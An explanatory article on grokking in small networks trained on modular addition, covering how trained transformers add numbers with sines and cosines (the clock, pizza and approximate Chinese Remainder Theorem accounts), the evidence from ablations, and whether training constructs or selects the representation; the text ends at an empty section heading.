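# Grokking of modular arithmetic as a case of acquiring a new representation

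## What is grokking, and why ask whether it creates a new representation?

In grokking, a neural network starts to answer unseen examples correctly long after it has fitted its training examples. Researchers at OpenAI first reported it in small networks that learned arithmetic operations from incomplete tables. Later work has most thoroughly analyzed the case of modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number. Once a network has grokked modular addition, its internal encoding, or representation, typically arranges the numbers on circles using sines and cosines, although nothing in the input suggests a circle. Researchers still dispute whether training creates this representation or finds it among the network's random initial weights.

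### The task and the network

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, because 8 + 5 = 13 and the clock starts again after 12. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023), an interactive article from Google, uses this example and calls modular addition "essentially the fruit fly of grokking". Experimenters replace the 12 with a prime number p, such as 67, 97 or 113. Modulo 113, 20 + 30 is 50 as usual, but 60 + 70 is 17, since 130 − 113 = 17. Each input is a whole number from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, and the entire task fits in a table with that many cells.

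A schoolchild filling in the table would use the order of the numbers, but the network's input doesn't include that order. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries (here 113) that are all 0 except for a single 1. Any two of these vectors are equally far apart, so 60 is no closer to 61 than it is to 5, and there are no decimal digits to suggest that 60 and 61 are neighbors.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, write a simple network for the task as

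f(a, b) = Σₘ ξₘ · σ(⟨h(a) + h(b), θₘ⟩).

Here h(a) is the embedding of a, the list of numbers the network uses to encode that input. Since the one-hot vector for a contains a single 1, multiplying it by the table of embedding weights picks out one column of the table, and training can set the numbers in that column to anything. The network adds the two embeddings. Each hidden neuron m then takes a weighted sum of the result, using its own weights θₘ, and applies a nonlinear function σ to that sum. This function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Every neuron contributes to a score for each possible answer from 0 to p − 1 through its output weights ξₘ, and the network outputs the answer with the highest total score.

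The network can't solve the task without the nonlinear function. In a purely linear network, the score of an answer c would be one number that depends on a plus another that depends on b. If a is fixed and b takes every value, each of the p possible answers is correct exactly once. Averaged over the table, the part of the correct answer's score that depends on a therefore equals the average of that part over all answers, and the same is true for b. Correct answers would score no better than average overall, so they could not score highest on every pair.

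Much of the best-known work uses the transformer, a somewhat larger design that also underlies language models. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The model's input is the sequence a, b, =, and its embeddings have 128 entries. An attention layer gathers information about a and b at the position of the equals sign, and 512 ReLU neurons process the result before the model outputs its scores.

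### How training proceeds

Before training, experimenters split the table at random. Nanda and colleagues took 30 percent of the pairs, about 3,800, as the training set. They used the other 8,900 or so, the test set, only to check the network. Random guessing would get fewer than one in a hundred of the test pairs right.

Training lowers a quantity called the loss. A function called softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over the training pairs. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, about 4.7, and one that is fully confident and always right has a loss of 0. Loss and accuracy can diverge, a point central to *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026). An answer counts as correct if it has the highest score,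 but the loss also depends on how confident the network is. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss after the network gets every training pair right.

The procedure that lowers the loss is gradient descent. At each step it computes, for every weight in the network, how a small change would affect the loss, and then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. Weight decay adds a constant pressure toward zero. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, the update for a weight w is roughly

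w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·g,

where g is the gradient, which practical optimizers such as AdamW rescale for each weight. Nanda and colleagues set η to 0.001 and λ to 1, so that each step shrinks every weight by a thousandth. If the gradient stops supporting a weight, that weight loses about 63 percent of its size within 1,000 steps. Over a long run, only weights that go on lowering the loss stay large. Nanda and colleagues ran 40,000 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the whole training set.

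A network can reach a low training loss by storing the 3,800 answers one by one, which leaves it at chance on the rest of the table, or by implementing a procedure that works for every pair. The training loss can be low either way, so we need the test set to tell which has happened.

### The discovery

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*, which they presented at a workshop in 2021 and released as a paper the following January. The word comes from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who used it for an understanding so thorough that the observer merges with the thing observed. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the OpenAI team made the finding by accident when a member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. Automatic tests later showed that the network had become accurate on unseen pairs. Researchers would normally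 have stopped the run much earlier, once the network had begun to memorize and its results on new data had begun to worsen.

Power and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and about 400,000 weights on tasks that included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects. For each task, they trained the network on a random fraction of the entries in the operation's table and tested whether it could fill in the rest, which they compare to solving a Sudoku.

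Their most striking example is division modulo 97, with half of the table used for training. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the unseen half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near one million, roughly a thousand times later than training accuracy. To show how late generalization can begin, the team switched off weight decay and allowed a million steps, whereas most of their other experiments used a weight decay of 1 and stopped at 100,000.

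The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table is used for training. For the permutation task, with training fractions around 25 to 30 percent, removing a further 1 percent of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. With larger fractions, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Weight decay helped more than any other intervention tried, and it more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most of the others. On the polynomial x³ + xy² + y, however, the networks never generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

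Nanda and colleagues then reproduced the effect in their smaller transformer. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 percent, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100 percent. They saw no grokking without weight decay or some other form of regularization (any pressure toward simpler solutions), which seems to conflict with the division run at OpenAI. Training length may partly explain the difference, since the OpenAI run lasted a million steps and theirs lasted 40,000. Nanda and colleagues also mention an argument by Thilak and colleagues that an instability in the optimizer can act as a hidden regularizer.

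Later work has defined grokking more precisely and made it look less mysterious. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, count a run as grokking if test accuracy first passes 95 percent at least 500 epochs after training accuracy has reached 100 percent. Any such threshold is a convention. Claims about grokking also need to be based on many runs, because small numerical differences can change the outcome of a single run. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, reports that changing only the floating-point environment, meaning the way a machine rounds its arithmetic, switches 16 to 19 percent of runs between grokking and not grokking, while the overall rate of grokking stays about the same.

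The delay is also a poor guide to whether the network has formed a new representation. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a classical method that fits a linear formula while penalizing large coefficients, and that suitable settings can lengthen the delay or remove it. A linear formula over given inputs has no hidden layer in which a new representation could form. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappears and test performance improves along with training performance. Neither the presence nor the absence of a delay shows whether a new representation has formed, so one has to look at the weights to find out.

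### Construction or selection?

Modular addition is unusually well suited to that kind of inspection, in large part because the input is so bare. Power and colleagues point out that, because each number is only an abstract symbol to the network, multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. For example, modulo 7, every nonzero number is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵, so multiplying 2 by 6 to get 5 amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 3. A network with one-hot inputs cannot distinguish the two tasks. If its embedding ends up arranging the symbols in a circle, that arrangement must come from the examples, the architecture, the training procedure or the random starting weights, since the symbols themselves carry no such structure.

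Researchers also know what algorithm the trained network uses: it turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered this algorithm and tested their account by removing parts of the computation and measuring how performance changed. The networks are small enough that researchers can run every possible pair of inputs through them, read every weight, and save a copy at any stage of training, including before it begins. But a complete account of one small network may not apply to large ones. The mathematician Mikhail Belkin told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything neural networks do.

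Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, separate the "reverse" question of which circuit a trained network implements from the "forward" question of why training produces that circuit. They note that training need not discover sines and cosines just because these can represent modular addition. Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as "the gradual amplification of structured mechanisms encoded in the weights", which does not specify whether those mechanisms existed at the start of training.

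On the construction reading, training builds a representation that was absent from the network's random starting weights. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan offer recent support for this reading. In small networks whose training loss varied by less than 8 percent, the share of hidden activity that depends only on the sum a + b rose from about 2 to 12 percent, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 percent.

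On the selection reading, training picks out and strengthens a representation or circuit that was latent in the starting weights. He et al. give a precise version in which waves of different frequencies compete within each neuron, and the initial weights determine which frequency wins.

Which of these readings is right bears on an old dispute in the philosophy of mind over whether anyone can learn a new primitive concept, meaning one not composed of other concepts. Jerry Fodor argued that no one can, and *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) reviews his arguments.

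## How does the trained network add numbers with sines and cosines?

The one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles, and picks the answer whose own angle best matches the total. Angles suit modular addition because they also wrap around. Modulo 113, totals of 130 and 17 give the same angle, so the network never has to subtract 113.

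### The algorithm step by step

A frequency is a whole number k that assigns each number a the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are in order around a circle. With k = 2, each step covers twice the angle, so counting from 0 to p goes around the circle twice. Because p is prime, every frequency from 1 to p − 1 gives each number a different position. Frequencies k and p − k produce mirror-image arrangements, which leaves 56 distinct frequencies for p = 113.

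The network stores the angle wa as two numbers, cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on the unit circle. It doesn't have to calculate them, because training can put these values in the embedding table as easily as any others.

Next, the network combines the points for a and b into a point for their sum. The angle-addition identities from school trigonometry give its coordinates:

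cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Every possible answer c then receives the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc).

Geometrically, the network rotates the point for the sum backward by the angle of each candidate answer c, then uses the cosine of the resulting angle to score how close the point is to angle zero. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when that angle is a whole number of turns, which happens only for the correct answer among the p candidates. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the scores.

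Most of this procedure is linear, including looking up the embedding and adding the scores. The scoring formula is linear too, because each output has a fixed c, so cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can hold. Only products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb) need a nonlinear function, because both factors change with the input. Nanda and colleagues call the whole procedure "Fourier multiplication", after the mathematics of breaking patterns down into waves. Here we call it the Fourier algorithm for short.

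### A worked example

Let p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the correct answer is 2. At k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, which puts 3 at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6 degrees. The embedding therefore holds the coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) for 3 and (0.623, −0.782) for 6. The identities give

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) ≈ −0.22

sin(w(a + b)) = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) ≈ 0.97.

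These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The table lists each answer's score at k = 1 and k = 2, and the total. Rounding explains any mismatch in the last digit.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at k = 1 | −0.223 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −0.901 |
| Score at k = 2 | −0.901 | −0.223 | 1 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
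| Total | −1.123 | 0.401 | 2 | 0.401 | −1.123 | −0.277 | −0.277 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer, 2, gets a score of 1, and its neighbors, 1 and 3, get 0.623. Adding k = 2 raises the right answer's score to 2 and lowers those neighbors' scores to 0.401, so the right answer's lead grows from 0.377 to 1.599. The lead grows because the two frequencies put different numbers next to each other on the circle. At k = 2, the answers closest to 2 are 5 and 6, which scored low at k = 1. Only the right answer is at the peak of both waves. If the network also used k = 3, the right answer would score 3 and every wrong answer −0.5.

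### Why one frequency is not enough

The 113 numbers sit close together on the circle. At k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbors score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, a difference of only about 0.0015. No other single frequency gives a larger gap, because changing k only rearranges the same 113 points. At k = 14, for example, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the ones 8 away from the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn.

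The network answers correctly if the right answer's logit is even slightly higher than the others, but a low loss requires a large lead. The transformer's final test loss was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 16 over the nearest wrong answers. With only one wave, the network would have to amplify it by a factor of about 10,000 to reach that lead, and weight decay penalizes the large weights this would take.

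Using several frequencies gives the right answer a clear lead with much less amplification. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with the frequencies their network used, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so the two waves nearly cancel. An answer off by 16 scores 0.99 and 0.96 at these frequencies, but −0.65 at k = 52. If all five waves have equal strength, the right answer scores 5 in total and the next-highest answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.59. An amplification of about 7 then produces the same lead that a single wave would need an amplification of 10,000 to reach.

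The number of frequencies needs to grow only slowly with p. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that a number proportional to the logarithm of p is enough to give the right answer a comfortable lead over every other answer, even if the frequencies are random. For p = 113, their formula gives four random frequencies at least a 50% chance of producing a lead of more than 0.4. In trained networks, they found that the number of frequencies grew approximately logarithmically over a wide range of moduli, although networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every available frequency. They found networks that use a single frequency only rarely, at the edge of the training settings they searched.

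### How the network multiplies waves

A ReLU neuron can't multiply two inputs directly. It's easiest to see how products can come out of this by replacing ReLU with squaring, as Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, did. Suppose a neuron receives one wave in a and one in b, with starting points shifted by the angles φ and ψ, known as phases. Squaring the sum of the two waves produces the cross term

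2·cos(wa + φ)·cos(wb + ψ) = cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) + cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ).

The first wave on the right depends on a + b, as the algorithm requires. The neuron's output also contains unwanted waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. To remove them, Gromov made the neuron's output weights a wave in c with phase φ + ψ. The phases then cancel in the a + b term, which becomes a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)) and so peaks at the right answer. This match between a neuron's input and output waves is called phase alignment. The phases of the unwanted terms still vary between neurons, so those terms largely average out over many neurons.

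Gromov calculated these weights from a formula, without training, and the resulting network reaches 100 percent accuracy if it has enough neurons. The result proves that this kind of network can run the algorithm, but not that training finds it.

The network can answer correctly even if some unwanted terms remain. He and colleagues analyzed a squaring network in which a and b share the same input weights and the neurons cover all frequencies with evenly spread phases. They proved that the scores then have a spike at the right answer and two spikes half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the false spikes are at 6 and 5, but the network still chooses the right answer, 2, because its spike is the tallest.

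ReLU can replace squaring because it equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term is linear and can't produce products, but |x| rises on both sides of zero, much as x² does. He and colleagues tested this by training a ReLU network modulo 23 and swapping its nonlinear function afterward. With |x| or x², accuracy stayed at 100 percent. With x, it fell to 4 percent, chance level for 23 answers. The function x³ did equally badly. It is nonlinear, but it is negative on one side of zero and positive on the other, so it lacks the symmetric part that the mechanism depends on.

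ReLU needs more neurons than squaring to reach similar accuracy, however. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) tested Gromov's cosine weights on addition modulo 97. With 128 neurons, the squaring network got 99.97 percent of pairs right and the ReLU network only 75 percent. With 512 neurons, both exceeded 99.9 percent. Swaroop also found that trained ReLU networks of this type have input weights closer to square waves than to smooth cosines, though their phases align in the same way.

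Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, objected that Nanda and colleagues had shown what the ReLU layer computes but not how. They studied transformers modulo 59 in which the attention layer always gives a and b equal weight. The ReLU neurons then receive an average of two waves,

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2)·cos(w(a + b)/2).

The second factor on the right is already a wave in a + b, but at half the required frequency, so the ReLU layer has to double it. Yip and colleagues showed that the neurons do so by approximating an integral over all phases φ from −π to π:

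∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)]·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c)).

Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, at the position given by its phase, and the output layer adds up these areas. In the network examined most closely, the sum differed from the exact integral by 3 to 5 percent. The scores still contain the factor cos(w(a − b)/2), which indicates that the network uses a variant of the Fourier algorithm.

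In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the attention layer also does some of the multiplying. It has four parts, called heads, each of which passes on a weighted mix of the information about a and b. The weights are waves in a and b, so applying them to the embeddings, which are also waves, produces products of waves. Two heads do this, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52, while the remaining two mainly make the embedding waves larger. Most of the multiplying at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore happen in the ReLU neurons.

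### Evidence from the trained transformer

Nanda and colleagues first broke the embedding down into waves and found that only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size. The later layers made significant use of five of these, the network's key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. This rules out the possibility that the network gave each number an arbitrary code, because the embedding would then have been spread across all 56 frequencies.

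Finding the waves in the network doesn't show that the network uses them to add. The philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) warn against that inference in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. If block letters spelling a word are thrown into a pond, a sufficiently good instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

The connection from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores provides stronger evidence. Nanda and colleagues could rebuild this table of weights almost perfectly from ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with an error below 0.55 percent of the table's overall size. They then measured what the neurons deliver to each pattern. For the cosine at k = 14, it was mainly

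44.6·cos(wa)·cos(wb) − 43.6·sin(wa)·sin(wb).

The angle-addition identity requires equal coefficients with opposite signs, and the network's coefficients come very close to this. Across the ten patterns, a single wave in a + b explained 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the neurons' output. A network that encoded its inputs as waves but combined them by some other rule would not show this match.

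Individual neurons fit the account less closely. For 433 of the 512, a formula containing only waves of one frequency and products of two such waves explained more than 85 percent of the variance in the neuron's activity, while the other 79 don't follow the pattern as well. Replacing the activity of those 433 neurons with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent and didn't change accuracy. The 44 neurons assigned to frequency 14 also affect the scores almost entirely through waves of frequency 14. The network therefore handles each frequency largely separately, which counts against any explanation that depends on mixing them.

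The final scores can be used to test the whole computation at once. The network produces 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, about 1.44 million in total. Nanda and colleagues fitted them with a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the key frequencies. This formula has only five adjustable coefficients, and it explained 95 percent of the variance in the scores. When the team replaced the real scores with the fitted formula, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the unexplained 5 percent was not needed for accurate predictions. In a different network, trained modulo 31, Sager and colleagues found that the fitted wave formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly.

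Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation, a method known as ablation. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, so the network uses all five. Deleting any other frequency did no harm, so they had not overlooked an important one. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 percent, evidently because the deleted material was noise. This improvement has no practical importance, since the loss was already tiny and the network already answered almost every pair correctly.

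Two more ablations targeted the neurons instead of the scores. The activity of 512 neurons can vary in 512 independent directions, and the algorithm should need only ten. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 a network would get by giving every answer equal probability. The other 502 directions therefore contain no backup method for solving the task.

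Millière and Buckner point out that ablations can make it hard to identify what a part of a network does, because networks often spread information over many neurons and damage to one part can disturb the rest. The problem is less serious here because Nanda and colleagues removed specific waves at or near the end of the computation.

Millière and Buckner also list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories set for calling something a representation. It must carry information about a feature, influence behavior in a way that suits the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. The fitted waves meet the first condition. Removing waves supports the second but can't settle the third. A more direct test would be to give the network the waves for 4 when the input is 3, and check whether it gives the answer to 4 + 6 when asked for 3 + 6.

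Nanda and colleagues repeated their main checks on four more networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. All four used the Fourier algorithm, with three or four key frequencies each. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the others instead lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. But the key frequencies differed between networks. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

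## Do all networks that solve the task learn the same representation?

Whether two networks have the same representation depends on how finely we classify representations. Philosophers distinguish a type from its tokens. For example, the word "noon" contains two letter types, n and o, and two tokens of each. In modular addition, the type is an encoding of the inputs as a few waves, and a token is the set of frequencies a particular network uses. A network with key frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31 and another with 40, 44 and 53 share a type but not a token. The type is limited to encodings with only a few waves because an arbitrary embedding is also a sum of waves, but spread across all the available frequencies.

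### The same kind of waves at different frequencies

Nanda and colleagues checked how widely this type of representation recurs by varying the amount of training data, the number of layers and the prime. They measured how concentrated each embedding was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if very few dominate. The table gives some of their results. The last column is the share of the variance in the scores explained by a sum of waves at the key frequencies.

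| Network | Key frequencies | Gini coefficient of embedding | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 113, 40% of pairs used for training | 17, 43, 49, 55 | 0.76 | 94.9% |
| p = 113, 70% of pairs used for training | 14, 15, 26 | 0.80 | 99.0% |
| p = 113, two layers | 14, 18, 29 | 0.59 | 91.8% |
| p = 109, first run | 6, 7, 22, 25 | 0.76 | 98.0% |
| p = 109, fifth run | 29, 37, 38, 49 | 0.76 | 97.9% |
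| p = 113, dropout of 20% | 1, 4, 7, 17, 22, 33, 40, 49, 55 | 0.19 | 71.3% |
| p = 113, dropout of 50% | 1, 4, 26, 46, 47, 55 | 0.26 | 89.4% |

The full series contains 21 networks trained with weight decay, and no two networks with the same prime learned the same set of frequencies. Nanda and colleagues concluded that all 21 use some version of the Fourier algorithm. The fit is poor for one network, trained on 80 percent of the pairs, where two key frequencies explain only 64 percent of the variance in the scores.

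The last two rows come from networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step, so the network can't depend on any one of them. The six dropout networks answered at least about 99.6 percent of the test pairs correctly, but their embeddings had Gini coefficients of only 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 under weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that these networks needed longer training and that dropout favors redundancy. A network can solve the task without a sparse embedding, so the training procedure helps determine the type of representation it learns.

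The same type of representation also appears in a different architecture. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network, which reads a, b and the equals sign in sequence and updates an internal state at each step. With modulus 113, the network learned the frequencies 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54. Removing any one of them left accuracy above 99 percent, but removing all six reduced it to chance.

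### Clock and pizza

Two networks can place the inputs on the same circles but add them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59. The standard kind used the Fourier algorithm, which the paper calls the clock. The other kind had constant attention, which always gives a and b equal weight, and used an algorithm the paper calls the pizza.

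The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. On a clock face, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both equal 6, and both midpoints lie between the center and 3. The sum 7 + 11 also equals 6 on a clock, and its midpoint lies on the same line through the center, but toward 9. Each of the 12 answers has its own line through the center, and the points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the disk. The network finds the answer by determining which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

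Since opposite slices stand for the same answer, the network needs a function that ignores sign, such as the absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute. As in the networks of Yip and colleagues, the network also has to double the midpoint's angle, from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b). Absolute values can do this too, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. Zhong and colleagues found a more elaborate version of this approximation in trained networks.

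The two algorithms give an answer c different scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

The additional factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the center, as is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at k = 1 a pair 29 apart comes close, and its scores shrink to about 3 percent of their full size. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embedding of the constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8 percent. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 percent, compared with 100 percent for the standard network.

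This pattern of errors is evidence that the two networks compute differently. The fit of the formulas is further evidence. For single circles of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores, and the clock formula explained about 75 percent. The pizza also depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to the embedding of a should affect a score exactly as the same change to the embedding of b would. On a scale where 100 percent means the two effects agree perfectly, the constant-attention network reached 99 percent and the standard one 33 percent.

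Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention partway between constant and fully learned. Networks with weak attention learned the pizza algorithm, while those with strong attention learned the clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch from the pizza to the clock, and some networks seemed to combine the two. Which algorithm a network learns therefore depends heavily on its architecture.

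Zhong and colleagues also found the strongest evidence against a universal type. Only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers passed their test for circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 percent of networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. But the test is strict because it requires each of the four main directions of variation in the embedding to be almost purely a wave of one frequency. An embedding that mixes two frequencies in one direction fails even if it consists entirely of waves. The looping curves resemble Lissajous figures, which are made by plotting waves of different frequencies against each other. Zhong and colleagues left these networks for later study, so it is unclear how many differ from the wave type and how many only lack the circular form.

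### A common scheme behind the variants

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention all carry out the same abstract algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. Of the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the answer is the only number in all the cosets.

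A prime modulus has no factors to divide by, so this method can't be used directly, but a wave can do something similar. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60, which form an exact coset. Modulo 67, the same numbers fall on neighboring points of the circle, each a sixty-seventh of a turn from the next. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. They proved that a first-layer ReLU neuron whose weights are waves is active only on an approximate coset that contains the correct answer. Neurons of other frequencies are active on different approximate cosets, and the correct answer is where they overlap.

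To test this account, they trained plain networks and transformers with one to four layers and replaced the neurons' activity with fitted waves. Across a wide range of training settings, accuracy did not fall. Simple waves in a and b were enough for every layer of the plain networks, but the later layers of the transformers also needed waves in a + b. When the modulus was 66, all the architectures favored frequencies that produce exact cosets, as expected if they were approximating the theorem.

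This scheme covers both the clock and the pizza because they differ in how a network combines its waves, which the scheme doesn't specify. It describes what Zhong and colleagues' two algorithms have in common, so it doesn't refute their work. It also suggests that the wave type extends to deeper networks, where clean circles are rare.

### How neurons combine their votes

He and colleagues explain how many inaccurate neurons can produce a correct answer together. Their main network has 512 ReLU neurons and learns addition modulo 23 from the full table. Each neuron has one frequency and an input phase φ, and its output phase is 2φ. If squaring replaces ReLU, the neuron adds to the score of each answer c an amount proportional to

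cos²(w(a − b)/2)·[cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2·cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is highest at the correct answer. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase, and one of them, 2·cos(wc + 2φ), is highest at the same answers whatever the inputs are. He et al. compare the neuron's contribution with a biased vote.

The errors cancel if the phases are evenly spread. For example, three neurons of the same frequency might have phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Doubling the phases gives 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and multiplying them by four gives 0, 240 and 480, which is the same as 120. Both sets of angles are evenly spaced around the circle, so each error term adds up to zero across the three neurons, while the correct term triples. In the trained network, the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly, and the neurons were of similar strength,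 so none could dominate the sum.

The factor in front of the brackets doesn't contain φ, so spreading the phases can't remove it. It is the square of the factor that weakens the pizza. Multiplying it by the correct term gives

½·cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼·cos(w(2b − c)).

Summed over all frequencies, the last two waves produce false peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the true peak. Larger weights widen the gap in height between the true peak and the false ones.

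Networks of this kind use every available frequency (11 of them modulo 23), so the set of frequencies is the same in every run. The runs differ in which neurons have which frequencies and phases.

### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two and a way to undo each combination. Another example is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on seven groups to see whether the Fourier algorithm is a special case of something more general.

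They proposed that it is. A group representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. For modular addition, the matrix for a can be a rotation by the angle wa, and each frequency gives a different representation. On their account, a network stores the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer c. For rotations, this comparison gives 2·cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the clock's score.

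Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned the same family of algorithms for every group, but the representations a network used varied with the random seed. They call this weak universality. Over 50 runs on S5, the number of representations each network used also varied, but most runs used the same two representations, and none used the largest one, which has six dimensions.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the S5 experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found that the neurons test for cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to fifth place. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from a trivial one-dimensional case.

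To run that test on two successive rearrangements, a neuron compares the place where the first one puts the object with the place whose contents the second one moves to fifth place. The neuron gives each of the five possible places a number for each input, chosen so that the two numbers add up to zero if the places match. A sum of zero then means that the combined rearrangement is in the coset. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement.

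Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on S5 or S6 and showed that more than 99 percent of the neurons respond at least partly according to cosets. They predicted that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would make the coset tests cleaner and lower the loss, and the loss did fall. Much of the earlier evidence fits both the coset account and the matrix multiplication account, because counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with those from matrix multiplication. The coset account explains more of the observations. It also fits the proposal by McCracken and colleagues that networks use approximate cosets for modular addition and exact cosets for permutations. McCracken and colleagues have not yet tested groups between these two extremes.

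### What the random start can explain

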